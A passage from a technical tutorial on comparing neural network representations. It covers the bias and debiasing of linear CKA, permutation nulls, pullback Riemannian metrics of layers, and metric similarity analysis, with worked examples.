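Linear CKA is the cosine between the matrices AAᵀ and BBᵀ, where A and B each hold a network's activations for n inputs and p units. It can be close to 1 even when the networks have nothing in common and every entry of A and B is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.

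Each diagonal entry of AAᵀ is a sum of p squares and averages p. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of p products of independent numbers. It averages zero, and its square averages p. When we multiply matching entries of the two tables, each of the n diagonal entries contributes about p², while the off-diagonal products cancel on average. The numerator is therefore about np². The squared size of each table is about np² from the diagonal plus n²p from the rest, so

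CKA ≈ np² / (np² + n²p) = p / (n + p).

With the smaller terms included, the ratio of the average numerator to the average denominator is p/(n + p + 1) without centring and p/(n + p) with centring.

| Inputs n | Units p | Linear CKA of unrelated random responses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 900 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 512 (averaged over positions) | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 25,088 (all positions kept) | 0.96 |

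The units of a real layer are correlated, so p overstates the effect. For correlated units, the same calculation has the *participation ratio*, γ = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², in place of p, where the λᵢ are the variances along the layer's principal components. The ratio equals p when all the variances are equal and approaches 1 when one component has nearly all the variance. It is 2 for the square in the previous section and 1.47 for the rectangle.

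For layers of widths p and q, the expected score with n inputs is about √(p/(n + p) · q/(n + q)). The bias can therefore change which representation scores higher in a comparison. In Murphy and colleagues' data, the primary visual cortex had an average of 997 voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) across three people, and the left fusiform face area had 112. If pure noise replaced the recordings for 720 images, the primary visual cortex would score about twice as high as the face area against any given layer, according to the formula.

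The problem remains when the networks are similar. Gröger and colleagues analyse a case in which each network's response mixes a shared random signal with a private one. As the layers get wider with a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 whatever its true value. If the true value is 0.25, the calculation above gives (p + 0.25n)/(n + p) for n inputs and p units. With 100 inputs and 900 units, this is 0.925, compared with 0.90 for unrelated networks.

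Other measures have different baselines. Procrustes scores also rise with width. CCA scores for unrelated data are highest when the number of units is close to the number of inputs. RSA with Spearman's correlation stays near zero because it leaves out the comparison of each input with itself. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours that two networks have in common. Its baseline for n inputs is k/(n − 1) regardless of width, which is about 0.01 for 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs.

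### Removing the bias

Adding inputs works but can be expensive. Keeping the baseline below 0.05 takes 19 times as many inputs as units, or 17,100 inputs for 900 independent units. Debiased CKA instead removes the diagonal, which is where the bias comes from. Let K and L be the two tables of similarities with their diagonals set to zero. Define

H(K, L) = [S + T_K T_L / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2R / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

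Here S is the sum of the products of matching entries, T_K and T_L are the sums of all entries in K and L, and R is the sum over inputs of each input's row total in K times its row total in L. The last two terms in the bracket do the centring. Debiased CKA is H(K, L)/√(H(K, K) · H(L, L)). It requires at least four inputs and can be negative.

For the square and the rectangle, ordinary CKA is 0.857 and debiased CKA is 0.693. The ordinary score is the right one if the four inputs are the only ones of interest. The debiased score estimates the CKA over a larger population from which the inputs are a random sample, though four inputs are far too few for a reliable estimate.

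Murphy and colleagues show how much the correction can matter. They compared two image classifiers with brain recordings under three conditions: the original data, the same data with the order of the images shuffled, and random numbers. Ordinary CKA was high for random numbers and only slightly lower for shuffled recordings than for the originals. Debiased CKA was about zero in both controls. It was small but positive for the original brain scans and reproduced the known pattern in which early visual areas resemble early layers. For magnetic recordings of brain activity (MEG), debiased CKA showed no similarity, although ordinary CKA was clearly positive.

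Measures that fit a mapping need *cross-validation*, which means fitting the mapping on some inputs and computing the score on others. Linear regression between unrelated random matrices has an expected R² of p/(n − 1) on the inputs used for fitting, which is 0.90 for 900 units and 1,000 inputs. On new inputs, its R² is zero or negative. Cross-validation also works for CCA and Procrustes. The two sets of inputs must not contain near-duplicates, such as neighbouring frames of a video, because a mapping that overfits one frame will also score well on the next.

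### When only some units are recorded

Neuroscientists record only a small fraction of the neurons in a brain region, which lowers similarity scores. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* models the recording as a random projection, X = X̃R, where X̃ holds the whole population's responses to a fixed set of inputs, R has independent Gaussian entries, and X has one column per recorded neuron.

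Each main direction of a population's activity corresponds to a pattern over the inputs, given by how strongly each input drives that direction. When few units are recorded, each estimated pattern is a blend of several true ones. Strong patterns remain recognisable, but weak ones are spread over so many others that they become unrecognisable, an effect called *eigenvector delocalization*. This reduces the overlap between the estimated patterns and those of another network, which lowers CKA and CCA.

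The correction reverses this process in three steps:

1. Assume that the population's variances follow a power law, and find the exponent that best explains the observed variances.
2. Use random matrix theory to calculate Q, a table of the expected overlaps between estimated and true patterns.
3. Find the table of true overlaps with the other network, with entries between 0 and 1, that comes closest to the observed overlaps when multiplied by Q.

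Only the strongest patterns can be recovered, but these carry the most weight in CKA. In a simulation with two identical populations, the method inferred a similarity close to 1 from about 20 units, while the uncorrected score was much lower. Another simulation compared two models with a brain. The first model shared the brain's three strongest patterns, and the second shared the next three but matched them more closely. The second model was more similar to the full population, but the first scored higher when only 30 units were recorded. In recordings from the visual area V2, restricted to 20 of 103 neurons, the correction raised the scores of all models and changed how some of them ranked.

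Chun and colleagues give a formula for the size of the effect. CKA that has been debiased for inputs only is, on average, about

CKA / √((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/q₂)),

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the participation ratios of the full populations, and q₁ and q₂ are the numbers of recorded units. Two identical populations with 300 equally strong directions and 200 recorded units each would score 0.40 instead of 1. Chun and colleagues' own estimator also removes the terms in the denominator that multiply a unit by itself, so it needs no assumption about a power law. A slight bias remains because CKA is a ratio of estimates.

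In artificial networks, all units are usually available, so the correction is unnecessary. It matters when someone keeps only a random subset of a wide layer's units to save memory.

### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two photographs of the same blue sky have similar pixel values, and the first layers of almost any network will respond to them similarly. Unrelated networks can therefore represent the same inputs as similar, even with unlimited data.

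Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with 20 CIFAR-10 images in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They made two random networks by adding large independent noise to every weight of an image classifier trained on ImageNet. In the first layer, the CKA between these two networks was 0.99. The original classifier and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10 are closely related, but the CKA between them was only 0.95.

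Their correction uses a third table, K⁰, which holds the similarities between the raw inputs. For each network's table K they compute

K′ = K − αK⁰,

choosing α by regression so that K′ is as small as possible. They then compare the two corrected tables. For CKA, they first remove the negative eigenvalues of K′, because a table of dot products can't have any. After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the related pair 0.72.

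In a larger experiment on the CIFAR-10 test set, Cui and colleagues tested how many of 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 were more similar to the ImageNet classifier than random networks were to each other. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA identified either none or 28% of the 50, depending on how the random networks were made, while corrected CKA identified all of them. From the fifth block onwards, both versions identified almost none. The correction also made similarity scores track the similarity between languages when a language model was trained further on each of them. But it barely improved the average rank correlation between similarity scores and accuracy on corrupted images, which rose from 0.139 to 0.145.

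Cui and colleagues used the ordinary, biased form of CKA in the first demonstration. Later work on sample size indicates that this bias is large with only 20 images, so the 0.99 may partly reflect it. The regression also assumes that input similarity adds linearly to a layer's table, which is less plausible in deep layers. Subtracting input similarity is also unsuitable when the question is whether two networks preserve the layout of their inputs, because it removes the structure the comparison is meant to measure.

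### A null distribution from shuffled inputs

A *permutation null* shows what scores a measure gives when the correspondence between inputs is broken. Gröger and colleagues turn it into a procedure for any similarity measure:

1. Compute the observed score s.
2. Shuffle the rows of one activation matrix and recompute the score. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as s, add one, and divide by the number of shuffles plus one. This is the p-value.
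4. Sort all the scores, including s, and find the threshold τ that marks the top 5%. With 200 shuffles, it is the 191st of the 201 scores.
5. Report the calibrated score (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

In the earlier example with a true CKA of 0.25, the observed score was 0.925 and unrelated networks averaged 0.90. Using this average as the threshold gives (0.925 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.90) = 0.25, the true value. The 5% threshold is slightly higher, so the calibrated score is slightly lower. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA. Unlike debiasing, shuffling also works for measures without a known correction. It is fast for CKA because a shuffle only reorders a table that is already computed. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers.

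If the reported score is the highest over all pairs of layers, the null must include that selection, because calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still favours deeper networks. Each shuffle should apply the same reordering to every layer of one network, and the highest resulting score goes into the null distribution. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses this procedure. Calibration of this kind has weakened some of the evidence that large models converge on shared representations.

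Shuffling assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If several rows come from the same image, sentence or video, we have to preserve that grouping when we shuffle, for example by moving whole groups together.

A permutation null does not generally remove similarity that comes from the inputs. Gröger and colleagues passed the same Gaussian inputs through two unrelated random networks and found that calibrated CKA stayed at zero, but this can't hold for all inputs. A wide random linear layer roughly preserves the dot products between its inputs. If 1,000 inputs vary along only ten directions, two such layers will have a CKA close to 1, while the shuffled scores will be about 0.01, so calibration would leave the score high. Comparing untrained networks on the same inputs gives a baseline that includes input similarity.

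### Uncertainty over inputs and seeds

A low p-value indicates that a score is higher than chance, but it doesn't measure how precisely we know the score. All 204 pairs of vision and language models in Gröger and colleagues' study were significant at the 5% level, though their calibrated scores differed widely.

We can measure uncertainty over inputs by computing the score on several random samples. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) averages nearest-neighbour overlap over ten samples of 1,000 inputs, and the spread of such scores shows how much the result depends on which inputs are drawn. The bootstrap draws inputs with replacement, so a sample can contain copies of the same input, which have identical representations within each network. The similarity-matrix entries for these pairs raise CKA just as the diagonal does, and debiasing doesn't remove them. We can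 avoid this by leaving out pairs of copies or sampling without replacement.

Estimating uncertainty over seeds requires training several networks. Five seeds give ten pairs, but the ten scores are not independent because each network appears in four pairs. A standard error that treats them as independent will usually be too small. Leaving out one network at a time and recomputing the average accounts for this dependence.

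An experiment can also vary both inputs and seeds. Cui and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to a classifier's weights and tested whether similarity to the original fell significantly at each step. They computed means and standard errors over 19 kinds of image corruption, then repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds. Ordinary CKA detected the fall in 18% of cases and corrected CKA in 29%.

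## Measuring how a layer stretches its input space

The measures so far compare where a finite set of responses lies in state space. None of them directly measures whether a layer amplifies a small change at one input and suppresses the same change at another. When inputs vary smoothly, we can measure this by differentiating the layer's activity with respect to the input. The derivatives at each input give a small matrix, the *pullback metric*, from which we can compute the lengths and angles that small input changes have in the layer. Here "metric" means a rule for measuring lengths on a surface, not a distance between two networks as in the discussion of the triangle inequality.

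Hauser and Ray applied this kind of geometry to neural networks in 2017, in *Principles of Riemannian Geometry in Neural Networks*. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues took up the effect of training in 2023, in *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?*

### From a small step to a matrix

Suppose m coordinates p₁, …, pₘ describe the inputs. They could be angles, or the position and size of an object in an image. An embedding turns the coordinates into an actual input, as when an angle θ becomes the pair (cos θ, sin θ), and the network turns that input into the activities z of n units. The derivation has three steps:

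1. Differentiate the activities with respect to each coordinate. The derivatives form the Jacobian J, with n rows and m columns. By the chain rule, J is the network's own Jacobian multiplied by that of the embedding.
2. Take a small step v in the coordinates. The response moves by approximately Jv.
3. Compute the squared length of this movement: (Jv)·(Jv) = vᵀJᵀJv = vᵀGv, where G = JᵀJ.

G is an m × m matrix regardless of the layer's width. Its entry in row i and column j is the dot product of columns i and j of J.

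Take a layer with three units and two input coordinates, and suppose that at some input the columns of J are (2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Then G has rows (4, 2) and (2, 3), and we can read three things from it:

- **Lengths.** A small step of size s in the first coordinate moves the response by √4 · s = 2s. The same step in the second coordinate moves it by √3 · s = 1.73s.
- **Angles.** The cosine of the angle between the two movements is 2/(2 · 1.73) = 0.577, so the angle is about 55 degrees. If the off-diagonal entry were zero, the layer would represent small changes in the two coordinates along perpendicular directions.
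- **Area.** A small square with sides s becomes a parallelogram with area √det G · s² = √(12 − 4) · s² = 2.83s².

For a longer path, we add up the lengths of its small steps, which means integrating √(vᵀGv) along the path.

Pellegrino and Chadwick point out that G contains all the information about the representation's intrinsic geometry. Rotating the state space by Q replaces J with QJ, and since QᵀQ is the identity, G stays the same. Adding a constant to all responses leaves their derivatives, and so G, unchanged. Multiplying all responses by c multiplies G by c².

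The entries of G depend on the input coordinates. Measuring an angle in degrees instead of radians divides its diagonal entry by about 3,283, the square of 180/π, but doesn't change the length of any path in the layer. Comparing the entry for an angle with the entry for an object's size therefore makes little sense unless the two coordinates have comparable units.

### Area and overall stretching

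To map stretching over the whole input manifold, we need to reduce G to a single number at each input. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino use two such numbers. The *volume density*, √det G, is the factor by which the layer enlarges a small patch (an area when m = 2). The *Dirichlet density* is

tr(G₀⁻¹G),

where G₀ is the metric of the input space itself, before the network acts. It adds up the squared stretching factors along perpendicular input directions. If the coordinates already measure true lengths at right angles in the input space, G₀ is the identity matrix and the Dirichlet density is the sum of G's diagonal entries. It would be 7 in the example above.

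The Dirichlet density doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because G₀ changes along with G. The volume density does, but dividing it by √det G₀ removes the dependence.

The volume and Dirichlet densities can disagree. If a layer stretches one direction threefold and compresses the perpendicular direction to a third, areas stay the same, so the volume density is 1, but the Dirichlet density is 9 + 1/9 ≈ 9.11. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino trained networks, starting from small random weights, to classify points in a disc by their angle around the centre. Both densities rose along the class boundaries, but the volume density rose less. A layer that stretches distances across a boundary but not along it would produce this pattern.

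Both densities also grow with the number of units n, because every unit adds to G. The Dirichlet density grows in proportion to n and the volume density in proportion to n^(m/2). With two coordinates (m = 2), both are proportional to n, so dividing them by n allows a comparison between layers of different width.

### A circle split into two classes

Pellegrino and Chadwick's network with three tanh units has one input coordinate, the angle θ, so G is a single number. It is the sum of the squared derivatives of the three units:

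G = Σᵢ (1 − zᵢ²)² (bᵢ cos θ − aᵢ sin θ)².

Their network also adds a constant to each unit's weighted sum, which changes zᵢ but not this formula. They drew the initial weights uniformly between −½ and ½ and trained the network for 1,000 steps, adding noise to the inputs.

An idealised solution shows why G should grow near the class boundaries, at 0 and 180 degrees. The correct answer depends only on the sign of sin θ, so suppose every unit ignores cos θ and has aᵢ = 0 and bᵢ = 2. Each unit's response is then tanh(2 sin θ), and

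G = 12 cos²θ (1 − tanh²(2 sin θ))².

| Angle from the boundary | G | Speed along the loop, √G |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 12 | 3.46 |
| 45° | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 90° (class centre) | 0 | 0 |

G decreases away from the boundary for two reasons. First, tanh levels off, so the units respond less to changes in their sums. Second, the sums themselves change more slowly, because sin θ is nearly constant around 90 degrees. As a result, half the length of the response's path lies within about 15 degrees of a boundary, although these angles make up only 17% of the circle.

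The initial weights can't stretch the input space this much. With weights of at most ½, each unit contributes at most ½ to G, so G is at most 1.5 at any angle. The units also stay close to the linear part of tanh, and G varies gently around the circle, with peaks that depend on the random weights.

This fits Pellegrino and Chadwick's finding that stretching near the boundaries appears only after training. When they repeated the comparison with other activation functions, the networks' geometries differed before training but were consistent afterwards. They take this as a hint of a shared mechanism. This is plausible for such a simple task, since any successful network has to separate neighbouring angles on either side of a boundary.

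### Two angles and a logical rule

With a single angle as input, the boundary between the angle's two categories is also the boundary between the two answers. Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, separate these boundaries by using two angles. Each angle is "on" in one half of its circle and "off" in the other, and the network has to apply a logical rule to the pair. For XOR the answer is 1 if exactly one angle is on, and for AND it is 1 if both are. The network receives the cosine and sine of each angle, so its inputs form a torus.

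The XOR network had four hidden tanh units. After training, its weights on the two cosines were close to zero when the boundaries were at 0 and 180 degrees. Setting them to exactly zero gives a formula for the hidden-layer metric:

Gᵢⱼ = cos θᵢ cos θⱼ Σₖ wₖᵢ wₖⱼ (1 − zₖ²)²,

where wₖᵢ is the weight from sin θᵢ to unit k, and zₖ is that unit's response. This is the two-angle version of the formula for the circle. The trained layer stretched the torus near the boundaries of each angle and compressed it elsewhere, so that a continuous angle became something close to an on–off variable.

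Brandon and colleagues then computed the metric at the output, treating the network's answer as the representation. The contrast with the hidden layer is clearest for AND and OR, because under XOR crossing any input boundary changes the answer, so the boundaries of the inputs and of the answer coincide. Under AND, switching the first angle on changes the answer only if the second is already on, so only half of the total length of the input boundaries separates different answers. In networks trained on AND and OR, the hidden layer stretched space near the input boundaries, and the output stretched it near the boundaries of the answer. The same pattern appeared with inputs from a plane instead of a torus. Brandon and colleagues conclude that the hidden layer makes the inputs discrete and the output reflects the logical rule.

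This division of labour requires more than one hidden layer. If a single hidden layer only turned each angle into an on–off variable, the readout would add one contribution from each angle. XOR requires a high total for the pairs on–off and off–on, and a low total for on–on and off–off. But both sets of pairs contain the same four contributions, so their combined totals are equal and no such readout exists. Some units in a network with one hidden layer must therefore combine the two angles.

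The metrics of the trained networks differed accordingly, although networks with one and two hidden layers solved XOR about equally well. With two hidden layers, the metric of the first had the same simple pattern of stretching at the input boundaries as in the AND and OR networks. With only one hidden layer, sensitivity also oscillated across those boundaries. The metric thus distinguished two ways of solving the task that accuracy did not, but the networks were small and their inputs were designed for the purpose.

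Brandon and colleagues found that adding random shifts to the angles during training weakened the stretching. As the shifts got larger, G became smaller near the boundaries and changed more gradually across them. The networks' outputs closely followed the probability, under Bayes' rule, that the true answer was 1 given the shifted angles. Near a boundary, a noisy angle is weak evidence of which side the original was on, so there is less reason to separate neighbouring inputs sharply.

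### Obtaining the coordinates and the Jacobian

In these examples, the researchers built the inputs from known angles. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Treating each number as a coordinate would give G more than 22 billion entries, most of which would describe pixel changes that never occur in photographs. We instead need a few coordinates along which the inputs vary meaningfully.

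Sometimes the experimenter controls such coordinates, for example by rendering an object at different orientations. Otherwise we have to construct them. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino do this in two ways:

- **Interpolation.** For a text-to-image model, they take the numerical representations of four prompts as the corners of a square and fill in the square with weighted averages. Two numbers between 0 and 1 then specify each input.
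- **A generative model.** For an image classifier, they encode three photographs with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a smaller set of numbers and reconstructs them. They mix the three codes in different proportions and decode the mixtures into new images.

Either method covers only part of the possible inputs, and another choice of prompts or photographs could give different results. The generative model also stretches space. Equal steps in the mixing proportions may change the decoded image a lot in one place and hardly at all in another, and G combines this effect with the classifier's stretching. To isolate the classifier's effect, we can set G₀ = J₀ᵀJ₀, where J₀ is the decoder's Jacobian, and use the Dirichlet density relative to G₀.

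Once we have coordinates, automatic differentiation can compute J by applying the chain rule to the network's code. Its forward mode needs one pass per coordinate, so two coordinates take only two passes, even for a layer with thousands of units. We can also estimate J by changing one coordinate slightly and dividing the change in activity by the size of the step. This *finite difference* doesn't require derivatives but is less accurate. At the boundary of the idealised circle network, where G is 12, a step of 10 degrees gives an estimate of 11.0 and a step of 1 degree gives 11.99.

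Both approaches require a network that we can run on any input. Brain recordings cover only the stimuli that were shown. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino note that one must therefore first fit a model to the activity, which usually requires densely sampled stimuli. RSA and CKA work with far sparser data.

### When the matrix loses rank or jumps

If some small step in the coordinates leaves the layer's activity unchanged to first order, G assigns that step a length of zero. G then has less than full rank, so its determinant is zero and it has no inverse.

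If a layer has fewer units than there are coordinates, G is always rank-deficient. The XOR network's output is a single number that depends on two angles, so its volume density is zero everywhere, and only the Dirichlet density can show where the output stretches space.

The rank of G can also drop at particular inputs. The idealised circle network gives the same response to 80 and 100 degrees because their sines are equal. It folds the circle flat at 90 degrees, where G is zero. The XOR networks do almost the same with both circles. In the formula for their metric, every entry that involves θ₁ contains cos θ₁, so G loses rank wherever θ₁ is 90 or 270 degrees.

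The fold also affects the *Gaussian curvature*, a measure of intrinsic bending computed from G and its derivatives. It is zero for a flat or rolled sheet, positive for a dome and negative for a saddle. Brandon and colleagues' formula for the curvature divides by cos⁴θ₁ cos⁴θ₂, so the curvature diverges at the folds. Noise during training lowered the curvature near the class centres, and enough noise made it negative.

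A low-rank G shows which input changes a layer discards, but it can't be used in calculations that invert G or divide by its smallest stretching factor, as some comparisons between two networks' metrics do. It is therefore worth checking the eigenvalues of G over the whole manifold before making such comparisons. Adding a small multiple of G₀ makes G invertible, but the result near a fold then depends on the size of that multiple.

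Activation functions with corners cause a different problem. The derivative of a ReLU unit is 0 when its weighted sum is negative and 1 when it is positive, so G jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. If the input depends linearly on the coordinates, G is constant between these jumps. The derivative doesn't exist at the corner, so software substitutes a conventional value. Randomly drawn inputs almost never land exactly on a corner, but points on a regular grid can. For example, a ReLU unit that computes 2 sin θ has corners at 0 and 180 degrees, which are the class boundaries of the circle task. Shifting the grid slightly avoids the problem for lengths and densities. Curvature also depends on the derivatives of G, so smooth activation functions such as tanh are better suited to measuring it.

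### The ruler in the hidden layer

G = JᵀJ uses the ordinary Euclidean length of a change in activity, in which every unit counts equally. This is a choice, and the function that a network computes doesn't settle it. As with Braun and colleagues' linear networks, we can transform a layer's responses by an invertible matrix D and let the next layer's weights W undo it. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, shows that this changes the pullback metric from JᵀJ to

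JᵀDᵀDJ.

Cain derives the formula for derivatives with respect to the network's weights, but the algebra is the same for input coordinates. At any single input where G has full rank, a suitable D can turn G into any other positive definite matrix of the same size.

Cain's experiments show how much such a change can alter other geometric quantities. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, inserting D and compensating in the classifier left every prediction the same. The cosine similarity between pairs of hidden responses changed by 0.13 on average, and about eight of each response's ten nearest neighbours remained the same. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the average change in cosine similarity was 0.05, and the effect on neighbours was similar. Because Cain chose the matrices D, the experiments do not establish that separately trained networks differ in this way.

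The architecture limits which changes can occur in practice. In a tanh layer, we can reorder the units, or flip the sign of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, without changing the outputs. Both operations are rotations or reflections of state space, so they leave G the same. A general D would require an extra linear layer after the tanh units. In a ReLU network, however, we can change G without changing the outputs by rescaling single units. Making a unit's responses ten times larger multiplies its contribution to G by 100.

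The finding that a layer stretches space near a boundary is less sensitive to D than a claim about which of two variables it stretches more. In the idealised circle network, all three units respond identically, so the responses lie on a straight line in state space. Any D then multiplies G by the same factor at every angle, so the stretching at the boundary stays just as large relative to the rest of the circle. With two angles, a D that amplifies the units responding to the first angle would make its boundaries look far more important than the second angle's.

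Cain recommends using quantities that D cannot change, or stating the coordinates. One option is to whiten the responses first, which replaces the Euclidean metric with the inverse of their covariance matrix Σ. Another is to measure lengths after applying the next layer's weights.

| Ruler | Metric | Effect of D | A step is long if it causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | JᵀJ | Becomes JᵀDᵀDJ | A large change in activity |
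| Whitened | JᵀΣ⁻¹J | None | A large change relative to how much the layer varies in that direction |
| Next layer's weights | JᵀWᵀWJ | None, if W compensates for D | A large change in the sums that the next layer receives |

As in CCA, whitening has the drawback of giving directions with little variance as much weight as the dominant ones. It also makes the metric at one input depend on which other inputs we used to estimate Σ. The third ruler ignores activity that the next layer doesn't use, which suits questions about the output but hides information that a different readout could recover. A milder option for ReLU layers is to divide each unit's responses by their standard deviation. This removes the units' arbitrary scales but amplifies units that are barely active.

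## Metric similarity analysis: comparing two networks' pullback metrics

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino's metric similarity analysis (MSA) compares how two networks stretch their input space. We compute the pullback metric G of each network at the same input, measure how much the two matrices differ, and average this difference over the input manifold. The layers being compared may have different widths, because the size of each matrix depends only on the number of input coordinates.

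### The spectral ratio at one input

Let G and G′ be the two networks' metrics at one input. A small step v has squared length vᵀGv in the first layer and vᵀG′v in the second. The ratio of these numbers shows how strongly the first layer stretches the step relative to the second. To find the steps with the largest and smallest ratios, we solve

Gv = λG′v.

With m input coordinates there are m solutions, and each *generalised eigenvalue* λ is the ratio for its step v. The *spectral ratio* distance is

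d(G, G′) = 1 − √(λmin/λmax).

The distance between the two pullback metrics is 0 when the ratio of the first layer's stretching to the second's is the same for every step, and it approaches 1 as these ratios become very unequal.

The square and rectangle used earlier have only four points each, so we can't take derivatives. We can treat the four inputs as samples from a continuous square with coordinates x₁ and x₂. Network A responds with (x₁, x₂) and network B with (2x₁, x₂). A's metric is then the identity matrix I everywhere, and B's is diag(4, 1). The eigenvalues of B's metric relative to A's are 4 and 1, so the distance is 1 − √(1/4) = 0.5.

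The steps with extreme ratios need not lie along the coordinate axes. If we compare the metric from the previous section with rows (4, 2) and (2, 3) to B's diag(4, 1), the eigenvalues satisfy

(4 − 4λ)(3 − λ) − 4 = 0,

which gives λ = 2 ± √2 and a distance of 0.59. The corresponding steps are (1, 4.83) and (1, −0.83). They are not perpendicular in the input coordinates, but both layers represent them as perpendicular.

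These steps also show where two networks differ, which the distance alone does not. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) similarly uses local sensitivity to find a pair of distortions of a chosen image that best separates a set of models. People can then look at the distortions and compare the models directly.

The spectral ratio is symmetric, because swapping the networks replaces each λ with 1/λ and leaves √(λmin/λmax) the same. It also obeys the triangle inequality. If G″ is a third metric, the ratio of G to G″ for any step is the ratio of G to G′ times the ratio of G′ to G″. The largest ratio is therefore at most the product of the two largest ratios, and the smallest is at least the product of the two smallest. Writing s for 1 − d, this means

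s(G, G″) ≥ s(G, G′) · s(G′, G″).

For two similarities s and s′, (1 − s)(1 − s′) is never negative, so 1 − ss′ is at most (1 − s) + (1 − s′). This gives the triangle inequality for d, and averaging over inputs preserves it. MSA is still not strictly a metric, because two different geometries can have distance 0.

### Averaging over the input manifold

The MSA distance is the average of the spectral ratio distance over the input manifold, and the MSA similarity is one minus this distance. The computation has six steps:

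1. Choose the input manifold, its coordinates and the function that turns coordinates into inputs.
2. Choose N points on the manifold, either on a grid or at random.
3. At each point, compute the Jacobians J and J′ of the two layers with respect to the coordinates.
4. Form G = JᵀJ and G′ = J′ᵀJ′.
5. Solve Gv = λG′v and record 1 − √(λmin/λmax).
6. Average the recorded values, weighting each point by the volume of the input manifold that it stands for.

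The weights matter when equal steps in the coordinates do not cover equal areas. Suppose the inputs lie on a sphere and we place a regular grid over latitude and longitude. The grid points crowd together near the poles, so we weight each one by the cosine of its latitude. In general, the weight is the grid's own integration weight times √det G₀, where G₀ is the metric of the input space. For random sampling, we can either draw points uniformly by volume and take a plain average, or draw them uniformly in the coordinates and weight them by √det G₀.

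A grid works well for one to three coordinates, but with ten values per coordinate, six coordinates would require a million points. The error of random sampling depends on the number of points, N, and not directly on the number of coordinates. Each recorded value lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.5, and 1,000 independent points drawn uniformly by volume give a standard error of at most 0.016.

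To compare every pair in a large collection of networks, we need to compute the Jacobians only once per network. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino report that MSA took about as long as other methods in their experiments. In their appendix, one formula for comparing flat and rolled surfaces omits the square root. Leaving it out would change the distance between the square and the rectangle from 0.5 to 0.75, so anyone publishing a score should state which version they used.

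Because MSA is an average over single inputs, it lacks the bias that the diagonal of a similarity table causes in CKA. However, unrelated networks can still have a low distance. For example, two linear layers with 500 units each, two orthonormal input coordinates, and independent Gaussian weights have an average distance of only about 0.08. Both layers nearly preserve the geometry of their inputs, so both metrics are close to a multiple of the identity. With 50 coordinates, the distance would be about 0.6, and with 256 about 0.93, because the largest and smallest ratios move apart as the number of directions grows. An MSA score therefore needs a baseline from untrained networks on the same manifold, and scores from manifolds of different dimension are not directly comparable.

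A permutation null is less suitable because it would compare one network's metric at one input with the other's at a different input, and the result would depend on the choice of coordinates.

### Which changes MSA ignores

Rotations, reflections and constant shifts of a layer's state space don't change G, so they don't change the MSA distance either. The distance also stays the same if we rotate each network's state space differently or bend a layer's surface without stretching it. Multiplying all of one network's responses by a constant multiplies every λ by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

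MSA also does not depend on the input coordinates, although the entries of G do. If we describe each step v by new coordinates w, with v = Aw for an invertible matrix A, the two metrics become AᵀGA and AᵀG′A. The eigenvalue equation is then

AᵀGAw = λAᵀG′Aw.

Multiplying both sides by the inverse of Aᵀ gives Gv = λG′v again, with the same eigenvalues. If the change of coordinates is nonlinear, A is its Jacobian and varies from input to input, but the argument holds at each one. The final score also stays the same, as long as the average is weighted by volume on the input manifold. We can therefore combine an angle with the size of an object without deciding how many degrees are equivalent to a centimetre. We still need to choose how to weight different parts of the manifold.

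General linear transformations of the state space change MSA, even when the network's outputs stay the same. If A is a ReLU layer, rescaling its first unit by a factor of two gives B, which is at an MSA distance of 0.5 from A. The whitened metric and the one that uses the next layer's weights both remove this difference.

### How far intrinsic and extrinsic scores can disagree

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino's proof that intrinsic and extrinsic differences can diverge without limit rests on two constructions, which compare MSA with Procrustes. The first makes the rolled sheet exact. For inputs with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, let one network lay the sheet out flat and let the other wrap it k times around a cylinder:

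- flat: (kπx₁, x₂, 0)
- wrapped: (cos(kπx₁), sin(kπx₁), x₂)

In the wrapped network, the derivatives with respect to x₁ are −kπ sin(kπx₁) and kπ cos(kπx₁), whose squares add up to k²π². Both networks therefore have the metric diag(k²π², 1) everywhere, and the MSA distance is 0. The Procrustes distance, after the best rotation and rescaling of the flat sheet and relative to the size of the wrapped one, is

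√(1 − 4/(k²π² + 1)).

| Number of turns k | Procrustes distance | MSA distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.795 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.949 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0 |

This example also shows a limitation of MSA. With two turns, inputs that have the same x₂ and x₁ = −1, 0 or 1 produce the same response, so no readout of the wrapped layer can tell them apart, although a linear readout of the flat layer could. MSA misses this difference because it compares only small neighbourhoods and cannot detect when distant inputs produce the same response. A loosely wound spiral would keep those responses distinct and have the same intrinsic geometry, but a linear readout would still work differently on it than on the flat sheet.

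The second construction compares a flat square, with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, to a finely rippled copy that also lies in the plane:

- flat: (x₁, x₂, 0)
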